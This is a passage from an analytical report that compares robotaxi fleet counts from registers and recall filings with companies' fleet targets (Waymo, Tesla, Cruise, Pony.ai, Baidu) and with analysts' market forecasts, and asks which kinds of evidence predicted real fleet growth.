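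Waymo then regained the lead and was 15 vehicles ahead on 17 November, until Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y that afternoon. IT之家 reported that Waymo had 874 Jaguars and 447 Ojais on the register. Hale reported 1,107 Cybercabs for 26 November, which would bring Tesla's total to about 1,840 if the number of Model Ys stayed at 734.

Tesla's lead on the register is a poor guide to how much driving each company does. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, while Waymo drove seven times as many each week nationally. Tesla's Dallas cars covered 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, according to IT之家's account of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report. That averages about 2,260 miles a day, which two dozen cars could cover at 100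 miles each.

### Does the register overstate Waymo too?

Tesla has attracted most of the suspicion about parked cars, but Waymo's Texas total is also hard to reconcile with its recall filings. Waymo's Texas list grew by 744 vehicles between 28 May and 17 November. Its driverless fleet nationwide grew by only about 697 over a longer period, from 20 April to November, during which it also launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September.

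Waymo could have moved cars to Texas from other states, or listed vehicles there before they were ready to drive alone, which would keep them out of the recall count. The Ojais are weak evidence for early listing. Waymo opened them to all riders in three cities in August, none of them in Texas, yet it had 447 listed in Texas three months later. If all 3,871 of the May Jaguars were still running in November, the recall count of 4,488 would include about 617 sixth-generation vehicles nationwide. If those included all 447 Texas Ojais, only 170 would be outside Texas. That seems low, since Herger saw about 102 Ojais at a single San Francisco depot in October. Either Waymo has retired many Jaguars since May or some of the Texas Ojais don't yet drive without a person.

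Nothing in the register can settle this, so a forecaster should treat it as an upper limit on each company's Texas fleet in service.

### City estimates and company figures

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates of Waymo's fleet for 1 September 2026. They put more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Uber supplied the figures for Austin (more than 300) and Atlanta (more than 200). Miami also had more than 200, Nashville more than 100, Dallas 100, and Orlando and Houston more than 50 each. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had "dozens".

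Herger added these up to at least 3,800. The ten cities with numbers total 3,600, so he seems to have assumed about 50 in each of the other four. Linear interpolation between the April and November recall counts gives a fleet of about 4,240 on that date. Herger's total is about a tenth lower, as expected when most of the city figures are given as "more than" some number. It may also leave out driverless cars that were not yet serving the public.

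The figure of about 4,000 vehicles that DiMauro reported in October is too low by about the same amount, since the same line gives nearly 4,400 by the middle of that month. Round public figures are therefore a safe lower bound on Waymo's fleet, but a forecast that starts from one will begin several hundred vehicles too low, which is four months of growth at the recent pace.

Bloomberg's estimates for the four Texas cities add up to roughly 500 vehicles, but Waymo had already listed 577 in the state three months earlier. The estimates are rough enough that error could explain the gap, though listing vehicles before they enter service would also make the listed count higher.

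Herger also used the city figures to roughly estimate rides. Waymo's Bay Area cars carry 1.4 million rides a month and make up just under a third of the fleet, so he put the national total at around 4 million a month. The estimate assumes that cars in Orlando or Denver are as busy as those in San Francisco. A newly opened city with a few dozen cars and a small service area may have far fewer riders per car, which wouldn't show up in a fleet count.

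### The world total

The most useful single figure for the global fleet comes from Berg Insight, a Swedish market research firm. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the firm counted 6,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and forecasts growth from there to 1.53 million by 2036. Berg Insight's definition of the industry covers commercial ride-hailing in which the automated system does the driving "either with or without an onboard safety driver", so the 6,500 may include cars with an employee in the front seat.

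Waymo had about 3,300 robotaxis at that date, half of Berg's total. The recall filings cover only cars that can drive without a person, so Waymo's share of the driverless fleet was probably above half. All other operators had the remaining 3,200 or so, in a market that Berg describes as concentrated in the United States, China and the Middle East. Malinga doesn't break down the 6,500 by company or by whether anyone sits in the front, so an outsider can't work out how many are driverless.

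By November 2026 Waymo had added nearly 1,200 vehicles to its year-end fleet. If the other operators' fleets had not grown, the world total by Berg's definition would be about 7,700. The true number is likely higher, since Tesla has listed well over a thousand cars in Texas. How much higher depends on how many of those cars carry passengers and on the size of Chinese fleets, which neither American recall filings nor the Texas register covers.

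## Company plans and vehicle orders compared with the fleets that followed

Companies have been announcing robotaxi fleets for about ten years, and enough of the deadlines have passed to compare targets with outcomes. The table lists the announcements with the clearest numbers. The last column is the target divided by the outcome, so 10 means the company announced ten times what it delivered, and a figure below 1 means it exceeded its target. A dash means the outcome was zero and the ratio is undefined.

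| Announced | Company | Target | Due | Outcome | Target ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Waymo (then Google) | about 100 Pacifica minivans | not given | about 100 | 1 |
| 2017 | Uber | up to 24,000 Volvos | not given | no self-driving fleet of its own | – |
| January 2018 | Waymo | "thousands" of Pacificas | not given | fewer than 1,000 | more than 2 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACEs | 2022 | at most about 700 in early 2022 | about 29 or more |
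| March 2018 | Waymo | the same 20,000 | no deadline | at least 3,871 by May 2026 | about 5 or less |
| May 2018 | Waymo | up to 62,000 more Pacificas | not given | fewer than 400 more | more than 155 |
| 2019 | Tesla | 1 million robotaxis | 2020 | 0 | – |
| 2021 | Baidu | service in 65 cities | 2025 | 22 cities | about 3 |
| 2022 | Cruise | $1 billion in revenue | 2025 | closed | – |
| early 2025 | Pony.ai | 1,000 robotaxis | end of 2025 | more than 1,100 | about 0.9 |
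| May 2025 | Waymo | over 2,000 more I-PACEs | end of 2026 | about 1,700 to 2,400 more by May 2026 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2025 | Tesla | 1,000 cars | a month after launch | 29 in Austin in December | more than 30 |
| 2025 | Tesla | 8 to 10 metro areas | end of 2025 | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| October 2025 | Tesla | 500 cars in Austin | end of 2025 | 30 to 36, with monitors | 14 to 17 |
| October 2025 | Tesla | 1,000 cars in the Bay Area | end of 2025 | about 130, with drivers | about 8 |
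| early 2026 | Tesla | 7 more cities | mid-2026 | at most 5 by September | 1.4 or more |

These are well-known announcements, not a random sample, and broken promises get more press than kept ones, so averaging the ratios would not show how much companies typically exaggerate.

Less specific forecasts from the same years were no more accurate. According to Gizmodo Australia, Lyft's president expected in 2016 that most of the company's rides would be fully autonomous within five years, and a Baidu executive expected in 2015 to be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. Honda set a smaller goal in 2017, which was to have a car by 2020 that could drive itself in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. It met that goal three months late.

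### Waymo's 82,000 cars

Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, agreed in May 2016 to produce about 100 Pacifica Hybrid minivans with the self-driving system built in, and Fiat Chrysler delivered another 500 in 2017 (Fortune, 2018). In January 2018 Fiat Chrysler committed to "thousands" more. In March Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced up to 20,000 I-PACEs, and on 31 May Waymo ordered up to 62,000 more Pacificas. Waymo had received 600 minivans by then and did not disclose when the order would be complete (Korosec, 2018, *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo’ Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans*).

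Waymo, which had 600 minivans at the time, was planning a fleet of 82,600 vehicles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Orders 62,000 Autonomous Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid Vans* compared that total with the roughly 305,000 taxis, limousines and ride-hailing cars then working in the United States. The planned fleet was more than a quarter of that size.

Both announcements contained the words "up to", which set a maximum but did not commit anyone to buying any cars. Journalists soon dropped the phrase. CleanTechnica's article has "up to 62,000" near the top, but a few paragraphs later it counts all 82,600 cars as ordered by Waymo. Five years later, Jalopnik's *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet* described a deal to buy 62,000.

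The Jaguar deadline was just as vague. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build the cars "in the first two years of production". Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), published the same day, gives the timing as "in the next few years". Only HeraldNet gave dates specific enough to check, with deliveries from 2020 to 2022.

Waymo took fewer than 1,000 Pacificas in total, according to Jalopnik. It already had 600 when it placed the big order, so that order added fewer than 400. On 30 March 2023, Waymo announced the retirement of the whole minivan fleet, which it replaced with Jaguars (MarkLines, *Waymo retires Chrysler Pacifica fleet*).

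Nobody has published a full count of Waymo's Jaguars, but fleet figures allow an estimate. In early 2022, when the delivery period was two thirds over, Waymo had about 700 vehicles of all models on the streets of California and Arizona, so it had at most about 700 Jaguars in use. Four years later NHTSA recorded 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, which Self Driving Cars 360's *Waymo Forced to Issue Second Software Fix in a Month* identifies as the one in the I-PACE fleet. Waymo must have received at least that many Jaguars. It took its last delivery in early 2025, so the final total is probably about 4,000, or a fifth of the 20,000.

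The ride forecast that came with the order was also too high. Waymo said 20,000 Jaguars could make about a million trips on a typical day, or 50 per car. In May 2025 its 1,500 cars were making 250,000 paid trips a week, or 24 per car per day. By March 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 a week, according to Electrek (2026), with roughly 3,700 cars, or 19 per car per day. At those rates, all 20,000 Jaguars would have made less than half the forecast number of trips.

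In 2018, extrapolating from the previous year's deliveries would have predicted Waymo's fleet much better than taking its vehicle orders at face value. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 500 minivans in 2017. Adding 500 vehicles a year to the 600 Waymo had in 2018 gives about 2,450 by early 2022, three and a half times the roughly 700 it had on the road. The orders implied a fleet 118 times the actual size.

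### Cars were not what Waymo lacked

The evidence suggests that Waymo's 2018 orders were not left unfilled because carmakers failed to build the vehicles. Jalopnik noted that many of Waymo's 700 cars in early 2022 were not in active use, so the company had little reason to take delivery of thousands more. Jaguar also kept making the I-PACE until December 2024, two years after the planned deliveries were due to end, which gave Waymo time to ask for the rest.

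Waymo did not yet have a working service in 2018. It had only begun carrying pre-approved riders without a test driver that spring, in the suburbs of Phoenix, and had not opened to the public. Its software and operations were limiting deployment at the time, and an order for base vehicles has no bearing on how quickly a company solves those problems.

Crowe said in 2018 that Uber had planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet, but doubted whether the plan had survived a fatal accident. Uber later stopped developing its own self-driving system.

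### The plan Waymo kept

On 5 May 2025 Waymo announced a much smaller plan, to build "over 2,000 more" autonomous I-PACEs through 2026 at the Mesa plant. It said it had more than 1,500 vehicles in commercial service in four cities and had received its final delivery from Jaguar. Levin (2025), in *Waymo Is Far From Done With The Jaguar I-Pace*, read the target date as the end of 2026 and noted that the plan would more than double the I-PACE fleet.

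Adding 2,000 vehicles to the existing 1,500 would bring the fleet to 3,500. According to the recall filings, the driverless fleet had 3,067 vehicles, all Jaguars, on 5 November 2025, and at least 3,871 Jaguars could drive themselves by 19 May 2026. If the fleet grew steadily between those dates, it reached 3,500 in mid-February 2026, more than ten months early.

The starting figure of 1,500 covered only cars in commercial service, a narrower group than the recall filings cover. If growth was steady, NHTSA's November 2025 count and the 1,212 cars of a year earlier imply that Waymo had about 2,100 driverless cars in early May 2025. From that base, it had added only about 1,750 by May 2026 and still had a few hundred left to add.

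Growth probably wasn't steady, though. Levin reported that the Mesa plant opened in the autumn of 2024 and had since been increasing production, so Waymo likely added vehicles more slowly before May 2025 than after it. In that case the baseline was below 2,100, and Waymo met the target early or came very close. On the least favourable assumption, it had completed 87% of the planned additions in 12 of the 20 months allowed.

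The plan was safe because Waymo already owned the cars. If 1,500 were in service and at least 3,871 eventually ran, then about 2,400 Jaguars were on lots, in the plant or in testing when Waymo made the announcement. Converting 2,000 of them in 20 months required 100 a month. The fleet grew by at least 150 a month over the next half year, and by about 260 a month if the 1,500 was nearly the whole driverless fleet.

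In the same announcement, Waymo said it planned to open in Atlanta, Miami and Washington, D.C., in 2026, a goal that depended less on the number of cars. By September 2026, Atlanta and Miami each had more than 200 Waymos, but Washington was not among the 14 cities where Bloomberg listed a Waymo fleet. Waymo had until the end of the year to open there.

Waymo's record can't establish that owning the base vehicles is why its 2025 plan worked and its 2018 orders did not, because by May 2025 it had both the cars and a service providing 250,000 paid trips a week. Tesla is the better test because it had cars but no such service.

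### Tesla's promises

In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. He expected a software update to turn customers' existing cars into robotaxis, so Tesla already had plenty of base vehicles. At the end of 2020 it had no robotaxis, and it didn't start its first service until more than four years later.

Tesla's 2025 promises were smaller and more specific. *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close* (Stumpf, 2025) collects them, including Musk's January statement that there would be Teslas "with no one in them" in Austin by June. The service opened in June, but with an employee in the passenger seat ready to stop the car. Musk also expected 1,000 cars within a month of the launch, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*.

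In July Musk suggested that half the US population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by the end of the year, TTNews reported. At year-end Tesla was operating in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Stumpf calculated that even with the five cities Musk wanted to add next, the service would reach about 15 million people, or 4.5% of the population.

The October forecast is the most useful one to check because it gave numbers and places and had only about two months to run. Teslarati quoted Musk as saying on a podcast that Tesla would "probably" have a thousand cars or more in the Bay Area and 500 or more in greater Austin by the end of the year. On 1 December, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) cited an online tracker that volunteers build by recording number plates. It listed 29 cars in Austin and 106 in the Bay Area. At the end of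 December, Stumpf put Austin at about three dozen and the Bay Area below 150.

IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* gave counts of about 30 and 130 and described the total as less than 5% of the target, but those counts add up to about 160 out of 1,500, or nearly 11%.

Volunteers can miss cars, so these outcomes might be too low. But when the Texas register opened on 28 May 2026 with 42 Teslas, the volunteers' tracker listed 39 driverless ones in the state. An error of that size would not explain a forecast that was off by a factor of 14.

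Tesla's record is worse if only paid rides without a human monitor count, because it gave none in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) dates the first such rides to 22 January 2026, when only "a few" of the vehicles ran without monitors.

#### Why spare cars did not help

IBTimes UK cited an estimate that Tesla delivered about 423,000 cars in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the 1,500 robotaxis in Musk's October forecast equaled about eight hours of deliveries. Tesla had easier access to base vehicles than any other operator has had, but its robotaxi fleet reached only a ninth of the target, which is strong evidence that having enough cars is not sufficient to meet a robotaxi target.

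Tesla lacked software good enough to run without a monitor and, in California, permission. TTNews reported in January 2026 that Tesla had yet to apply to test cars in the state without safety drivers. Anyone could have checked for an application in October 2025, and its absence made a driverless Bay Area fleet by December close to impossible. While each car needs an employee on board, the fleet can also grow only as fast as the company hires them.

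Riders noticed the shortage. A colleague of Stumpf's who visited Austin in December often waited 15 to 25 minutes for a ride downtown, and sometimes the app refused the ride altogether. Early in 2026, Electrek used the tracker's data to estimate that the Austin service was available for only 19% of its operating hours over two days.

#### Company figures for the present

Tesla's reports of its current fleet were no more reliable than its targets, although forecasters usually trust a company's current figures more. On the January 2026 earnings call, Musk put the fleet at 500 across Austin and San Francisco (Fortune, 2026), while independent trackers counted about 200. Electrek reported that he also suggested monthly doubling could bring it to 2 million within a year. Doubling 500 cars 12 times does give 2,048,000. On that schedule Tesla would have needed about 500,000 cars by late November,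 when it had fewer than 2,000 on the Texas register.

Tesla came closer with its plan for new cities. Early in 2026 it aimed to open in Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas by the middle of the year. By 3 September it had expanded to five cities besides Austin, all in Texas and Florida, and had more than 200 cars running without monitors, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Phoenix and Las Vegas therefore had not opened two months after the deadline. The ratio of planned to opened cities was 1.4, compared with a ratio between 4 and 5 for the previous year's plan.

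### Cruise, which had nearly everything

General Motors bought the self-driving company Cruise in 2016 and aimed to launch a commercial service in 2019. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about three years late. That year it forecast $1 billion in revenue for 2025. It expected much of its growth to come from the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that it had unveiled in January 2020 and that GM planned to build in Detroit.

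On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles, a rough indication of its fleet size. GM halted the Origin in July 2024 and in December ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion. Levin's survey of the market five months later lists Cruise among the rivals that had closed.

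In September 2023, Cruise had cars, a factory, a wealthy parent company and paying riders, so a forecaster counting its vehicles would have had good reason to expect a larger fleet by Christmas. By then, none of its cars was carrying the public. Vehicle counts don't predict a crash or a regulator's response to it, so a forecast based on them should include some chance that the fleet drops to zero. That risk is presumably higher for operators that have less safety data than Waymo or operate in only one state.

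The Origin also needed an exemption from federal safety standards written for cars with steering wheels. GM applied for one in 2022 but never received it. As with the Tesla Bay Area fleet, it was publicly known that the permission was missing while the targets were still in force.

### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

Pony.ai is the clearest example of a company meeting its fleet target on time. It started 2025 with about 300 vehicles and aimed for 1,000 by the end of the year. It began producing its seventh-generation car in the middle of 2025 and reported more than 1,100 robotaxis at the end of December. When the fleet began to grow, the company was already running paid driverless service in large Chinese cities, and carmakers were building the new model to its specification. In November 2025 it set a target of more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

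WeRide reported in January 2026 that its fleet had passed 1,000 robotaxis. Its main goal, tens of thousands by 2030, is too far off to evaluate yet.

Baidu's Apollo Go has mostly set targets for the number of cities it serves. In 2021 Baidu planned to operate in 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030, but in the autumn of 2025 it was in 22. City targets are a poor guide to fleet size because an operator can launch in a city with 20 cars. Apollo Go's fleet had passed 1,000 vehicles by May 2025.

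All of these fleet counts come from the companies themselves, and there are no recall filings to check them against. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide together reported a little over 3,100 vehicles, close to the total of about 3,200 left after subtracting Waymo's fleet from Berg Insight's world count for the end of 2025. This is weak confirmation, since Berg may well have started from the same company figures.

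### What the kept promises had in common

The form of a commitment matters more than its size. Three of the announcements were for "up to" some number of vehicles, and Waymo and Uber fell short of all three by a factor of five or more. The early agreement for about 100 Pacificas was small and specific, and Fiat Chrysler delivered those vans and then 500 more. The sample has no large firm order with a cancellation penalty, so it is unclear whether a binding contract would have led the companies to meet the 2018 numbers. A company with idle cars might have paid the penalty rather than take more.

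Funding allows a robotaxi fleet to grow, but it is a poor predictor of how much the fleet will grow. GM spent over $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt for expansion in September 2026, according to Stumpf, and Herger gives an estimated cost of $98,000 to $115,000 for each Ojai van. The debt would cover more than 43,000 vans at the higher price, but Waymo plans to have imported only 5,100 by the end of the year.

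Short deadlines and slower planned growth don't explain the successes either. Musk's October 2025 forecast covered only two months and missed by a factor of nine. Waymo didn't grow from 600 vehicles in March 2018 to 20,000 at the end of 2022, which would have required its fleet to double about every 11 months. Pony.ai met its target with a fleet that doubled about every six months in 2025.

Both operators that met their 2025 targets already had a driverless service with paying riders and a visible supply of vehicles, either on a lot or coming off a production line. Waymo in 2018 and Tesla in 2025 had the vehicles or could easily have obtained them, but neither had a public service without a person in the car. Cruise had both the service and the vehicle supply until it lost its permits, so the combination is necessary for growth but doesn't guarantee it.

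Two successes are weak evidence for a rule, and a pattern like this is easier to find in hindsight than to use for forecasting. Tesla provides a small test, because it had more than enough cars throughout and only its use of monitors changed. After it began running some cars without monitors in January 2026, its expansion still came late, but it opened in up to five of the seven cities it had named, compared with two of at least eight the year before.

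## Analysts' robotaxi projections compared with the outcomes

Analysts used the companies' promises as evidence in at least one long-running forecast. IHS Automotive, a car industry consultancy, published its first forecast of self-driving car sales at the end of 2013. It has since updated the forecast under the names IHS Markit and S&P Global Mobility, and three of the years it forecast have now passed.

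### One firm's forecast through four editions

| Edition | Sales in 2021 | Sales in 2025 | Sales in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | – | 230,000 | 11.8 million |
| June 2016 | – | nearly 600,000 | 21 million |
| January 2018 | 51,000 | nearly 1 million | – |
| September 2023 | – | – | under 800,000 robotaxis and similar vehicles |
| Outcome | Waymo's whole fleet was about 700 | at most 6,500 | |

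The forecasts are for worldwide sales in a single year, while the 2025 outcome is Berg Insight's year-end count of all the world's robotaxis, 6,500. Even if operators had bought all of them in 2025, the first edition's forecast would have been too high by a factor of 35, the second's by 92 and the third's by about 150. The first forecast, made eleven years ahead, was the most accurate, and each revision was further off.

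In 2016 IHS nearly doubled its forecast of autonomous vehicle sales in 2035. Gardner Web's *Autonomous Vehicle Sales Forecasted to Top 21 Million Units by 2035* attributed the increase to a wave of announcements, investments and partnerships. Korosec (2016), in *Autonomous Car Sales Will Hit 21 Million by 2035, IHS Says*, listed several from the preceding months. General Motors had paid more than $1 billion for Cruise and invested $500 million in Lyft, and Google had agreed with Fiat Chrysler to build self-driving minivans. IHS also expected the 2020 Tokyo Olympics to speed up deployment. In 2018 IHS Markit's *Autonomous Vehicle Sales to Surpass 33 Million Annually in 2040* cited announcements by General Motors, Waymo and Uber to support its forecast of thousands of driverless cars on ride-hailing platforms by 2019. Waymo and Cruise both fell far short of that.

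The IHS forecast was therefore not an independent check on companies' statements. Investment shows how much companies want a product, but IHS used it to estimate when the product would arrive.

The firm lowered its forecast in 2023. S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023) forecast that fewer than 6% of light vehicles sold in 2035 would have any Level 4 function, even one that only parks the car. If the market were the same size as in 2015, that would be about 5 million vehicles, less than a quarter of the 2016 forecast. Jeremy Carlson, who had also spoken for the firm about the 2016 and 2018 forecasts, still thought sales in the hundreds of thousands a year "quite likely" before 2030. In March 2025 S&P Global (2025) called the outlook for Level 4 sales subdued.

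IHS raised its projections while robotaxi fleets were barely growing and lowered them shortly before the largest fleet, Waymo's, started growing quickly. A Waymo recall covered 444 vehicles running in January 2024, and the company had ten times as many by November 2026. It is too early to judge whether the IHS figure for 2035 is now too low.

### What the forecasts counted

IHS's forecasts cover more than robotaxis. The first edition counted a car as self-driving if it needed no attention from its driver, according to TradeArabia's *Self-driving cars to form 9pc of global auto sales* (2014). Of the 11.8 million sales it forecast for 2035, 7 million were cars that a person could also drive, according to F&I and Showroom's *Self-Driving Cars Stepping Into the Industry’s Driver’s Seat* (2013). Private buyers would have bought many of these, so comparing the forecast with robotaxi fleets is slightly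 unfair. But the industry leaders in McKinsey's most recent survey expect robotaxis to come before private Level 4 cars, so private sales can't have closed much of the gap by 2025.

The 2016 figure of 600,000 makes sense only as a forecast of cars that drive themselves. Gardner Web described it as covering "semi- and fully autonomous" vehicles, but partial automation was already common, so the forecast would then have been far too low. In a July 2016 interview with Durbin (2016) in *Insider Q&A*, Carlson said that electronic stability control, a feature of ordinary cars, included semi-autonomous functions.

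Some forecasts still use looser definitions. MarketsandMarkets' *Self-Driving Cars Market worth 51,213 thousand units in 2035* (2026) puts the market at 31.5 million units in 2026, nearly 5,000 times Berg Insight's count of robotaxis a year earlier. Almost all of those units must be cars with driver assistance, but a reader who sees only "self-driving cars" in a headline could mistake the figure for a robotaxi forecast.

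### Taking a market-size model apart

Arbib and Seba (2017), of the research group RethinkX, forecast that fleets of self-driving electric cars would carry 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. They expected the number of passenger vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million to 44 million, including about 26 million robotaxis.

They started from distance travelled, without counting riders or trips separately. Total travel would grow by half from its 2015 level to 6 trillion passenger miles a year, or about 47 miles a day for each of some 350 million people. Robotaxis would take 95% of that, which is 5.7 trillion. Each robotaxi would drive 100,000 miles a year, ten times as far as a private car. Dividing 5.7 trillion by 26 million vehicles gives about 219,000 passenger miles per vehicle, so the average car must have had 2.2 people in it:

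```
robotaxis = passenger miles × robotaxi share ÷ passenger miles per robotaxi
          = 6 trillion × 95% ÷ 219,000
          ≈ 26 million
```

Waymo's figures for March 2026 show how far each input is from present conditions. The company was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week with about 3,700 cars. If an average trip covers 10 passenger miles, for example two people travelling five miles, that is about 260 million passenger miles a year.

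| Input | Arbib and Seba, 2030 | Waymo, spring 2026 | Projection ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger miles a year | 6 trillion | 4 trillion (2015 level) | 1.5 |
| Share carried by robotaxis | 95% | 0.0065% | about 14,600 |
| Passenger miles per robotaxi | 219,000 | about 70,000 | about 3 |
| Robotaxis | 26 million | about 3,700 | about 7,000 |

Almost all of the error comes from the share. With the actual share and the other two inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 1,800 robotaxis, roughly half of Waymo's real fleet. If we correct the other two inputs and leave the share at 95%, it gives 54 million, which is even further off. The guess about trip length hardly matters, because a shorter trip lowers the share and the passenger miles per car equally, so the effects cancel.

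CleanTechnica questioned the projection's mileage assumption, noting that today's taxis cover about 45,000 miles a year. The objection is reasonable, but if robotaxis drove only that far, the country would need more than twice as many of them as projected.

The projection is for 2030, so its outcome isn't known yet in 2026. But even if Waymo reached its goal of 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and then doubled its fleet every year, it would have 160,000 at the end of 2030, and the projection would be about 160 times too high.

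Arbib and Seba's projected share was so wrong because they expected people to switch once riding cost far less than owning a car, and they used an adoption curve like the smartphone's, which was faster than IHS's gradual one. The price has not fallen as they expected. Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) put the early cost of robotaxi service at $5 to $10 per kilometre in *Here at Last*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study. The German car journalist Kunde (2026), in *Robotaxis*, also found that the cost was still far above that of a private car.

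Supply also matters, because a robotaxi operator has to prepare each city separately, whereas a shop anywhere can sell a smartphone on the day it arrives. Regulators let robotaxis carry the public at about the time RethinkX expected, but in 2020 a service was open only in Phoenix. Approval then came place by place, which the adoption curve did not account for.

The 2017 vehicle count would have been a useful warning, because going from Waymo's 600 minivans to 26 million robotaxis by 2030 would require the number to more than double every year for 13 years.

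### Expert surveys with a moving date

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry three times about when robotaxis will operate on a large scale. The 75 executives surveyed for *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* in 2021 expected this in 2026 or later. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reported that by 2023 timelines for all kinds of autonomous vehicle had slipped by two to three years on average, and that respondents expected large-scale robotaxi service by 2030. *Where to next?* reported a further slip of one to two years across most uses, with robotaxis moving from 2029 to 2030.

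The two later articles don't quite agree, since the 2023 one had already given 2030, but rounding may explain the difference. The third article mentions more than 450,000 weekly commercial rides in the United States, which dates it to around the end of 2025. Large-scale service was forecast to be at least five years away in 2021, up to seven in 2023, and four or five at the time of the third survey. The forecast date for robotaxis has slipped less recently than it did before, which fits with the growth of real fleets. None of the articles defines "large scale" as a number of vehicles, so nobody will be able to say exactly when the forecast came true.

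The surveys also point to a weakness in the market-size method, which starts from demand. In both 2021 and 2023, about 60% of respondents named regulation as the main bottleneck, and in 2021 they named a lack of consumer demand least often.

### Projections now in circulation

The table gives the main current projections for the world market, including the Counterpoint Research projection described earlier. The last column shows the yearly growth needed to get from 6,500 vehicles at the end of 2025 to each projected number.

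| Forecaster | Year | Vehicles | Yearly revenue | Revenue per vehicle | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, low | 2035 | 700,000 | – | – | 60% |
| McKinsey, cautious | 2035 | 1 million | $190 billion | $190,000 | 65% |
| Berg Insight | 2036 | 1.53 million | $159 billion | $104,000 | 64% |
| McKinsey, optimistic | 2035 | 2.5 million | $430 billion | $172,000 | 81% |
| BCG, high | 2035 | 3 million | – | – | 85% |
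| Counterpoint Research | 2035 | 3.6 million | $168 billion | $47,000 | 88% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2035 | – | $415 billion | – | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 2040 | – | $1 trillion | – | – |

Kunde reported the McKinsey scenarios, which include driverless shuttles. They come from a model of supply and demand in the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, and a survey of more than 20,000 travellers. FinanzNachrichten's *Robotaxis* (2026) reports what Goldman Sachs projected, and Chen's *China's lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market* (2026) gives the Morgan Stanley figure.

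Forecasts of vehicle numbers for 2035 differ by a factor of five, which is explained by differences in growth rates compounding over time. Revenue per vehicle differs by a factor of four, which is harder to justify because analysts can check it against robotaxis already in service. A Waymo makes roughly 19 to 24 paid trips a day. At that rate, McKinsey's cautious scenario requires average revenue of $22 to $27 a trip, and Counterpoint's forecast requires $5 to $7. McKinsey's figure looks high for a global fleet with many cars in China, where fares are low, and Counterpoint's looks low for one with many cars in the United States. Counterpoint also forecasts a larger fleet but less total revenue than McKinsey, so which firm is more optimistic depends on whether the forecasts are ranked by vehicles or by revenue.

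Berg Insight's forecast for 2036 works out to 2.6 times as much fare revenue per robotaxi as its figures for 2025. Malinga reported fare revenue of $260 million in 2025, or $40,000 for each robotaxi in the fleet at the end of the year. Part of the difference is probably because many of the 2025 cars were new and had worked for only a few months.

Few of these projections rest on anything an outsider could count. Morgan Stanley based its projection on the cost of parts, which it expected to fall to between $35,000 and $40,000 per Chinese-made vehicle in 2027. From that, it projected that services would cover the vehicles' operating costs by 2028 and operate at scale by 2030. The cost of parts is at least a physical input, and readers will soon be able to check the forecast against suppliers' prices. But while cheap parts make a large fleet affordable, they don't determine how many cars a factory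 will build or a city will allow.

### BCG's case for gradual growth

The BCG study uses the most physical inputs. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimated that an operator needs up to two years and $15 million to $30 million to start commercial service in a new American city. Most of the money goes on software, connectivity and mapping. Approval for driverless service can take about two years, and setting up charging, parking and staff takes up to two more, though some of this work can overlap. Mapping, testing and launch take another six to 18 months.

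The study found that operators also expand slowly within a city, typically adding only 250 to 300 cars a year once they have started. Its summary gives four to six years to cover a whole service area, but the body of the study gives at least three years to cover a third of the area and six to ten to cover 80%. The service area is only about a fifth of a typical sprawling American metropolitan area.

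The two years are a more serious limit on operators than money, which is unlikely to hold them back. At Herger's estimated price for an Ojai van, 250 to 300 of them cost about $25 million to $35 million, so opening a city costs about as much as the first year's vehicles. Entering 25 more cities would cost at most $750 million, a small part of the $5 billion that Waymo borrowed.

City openings are easier to forecast than fleet sizes because outsiders can look for signs of preparation, such as permit applications and mapping cars. Kunde gave McKinsey's count of American cities with commercial robotaxi rides as three at the end of 2024, six a year later and 15 in September 2026, with about 40 possible by the end of 2027. If BCG's lead time is right, operators must already be preparing most of the other 25. At the recent pace of one new city a month, the total would reach only 30 by the end of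 2027. The World Economic Forum (2025) expected robotaxis in "large numbers" in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, a stricter test than McKinsey's count of cities with any commercial service.

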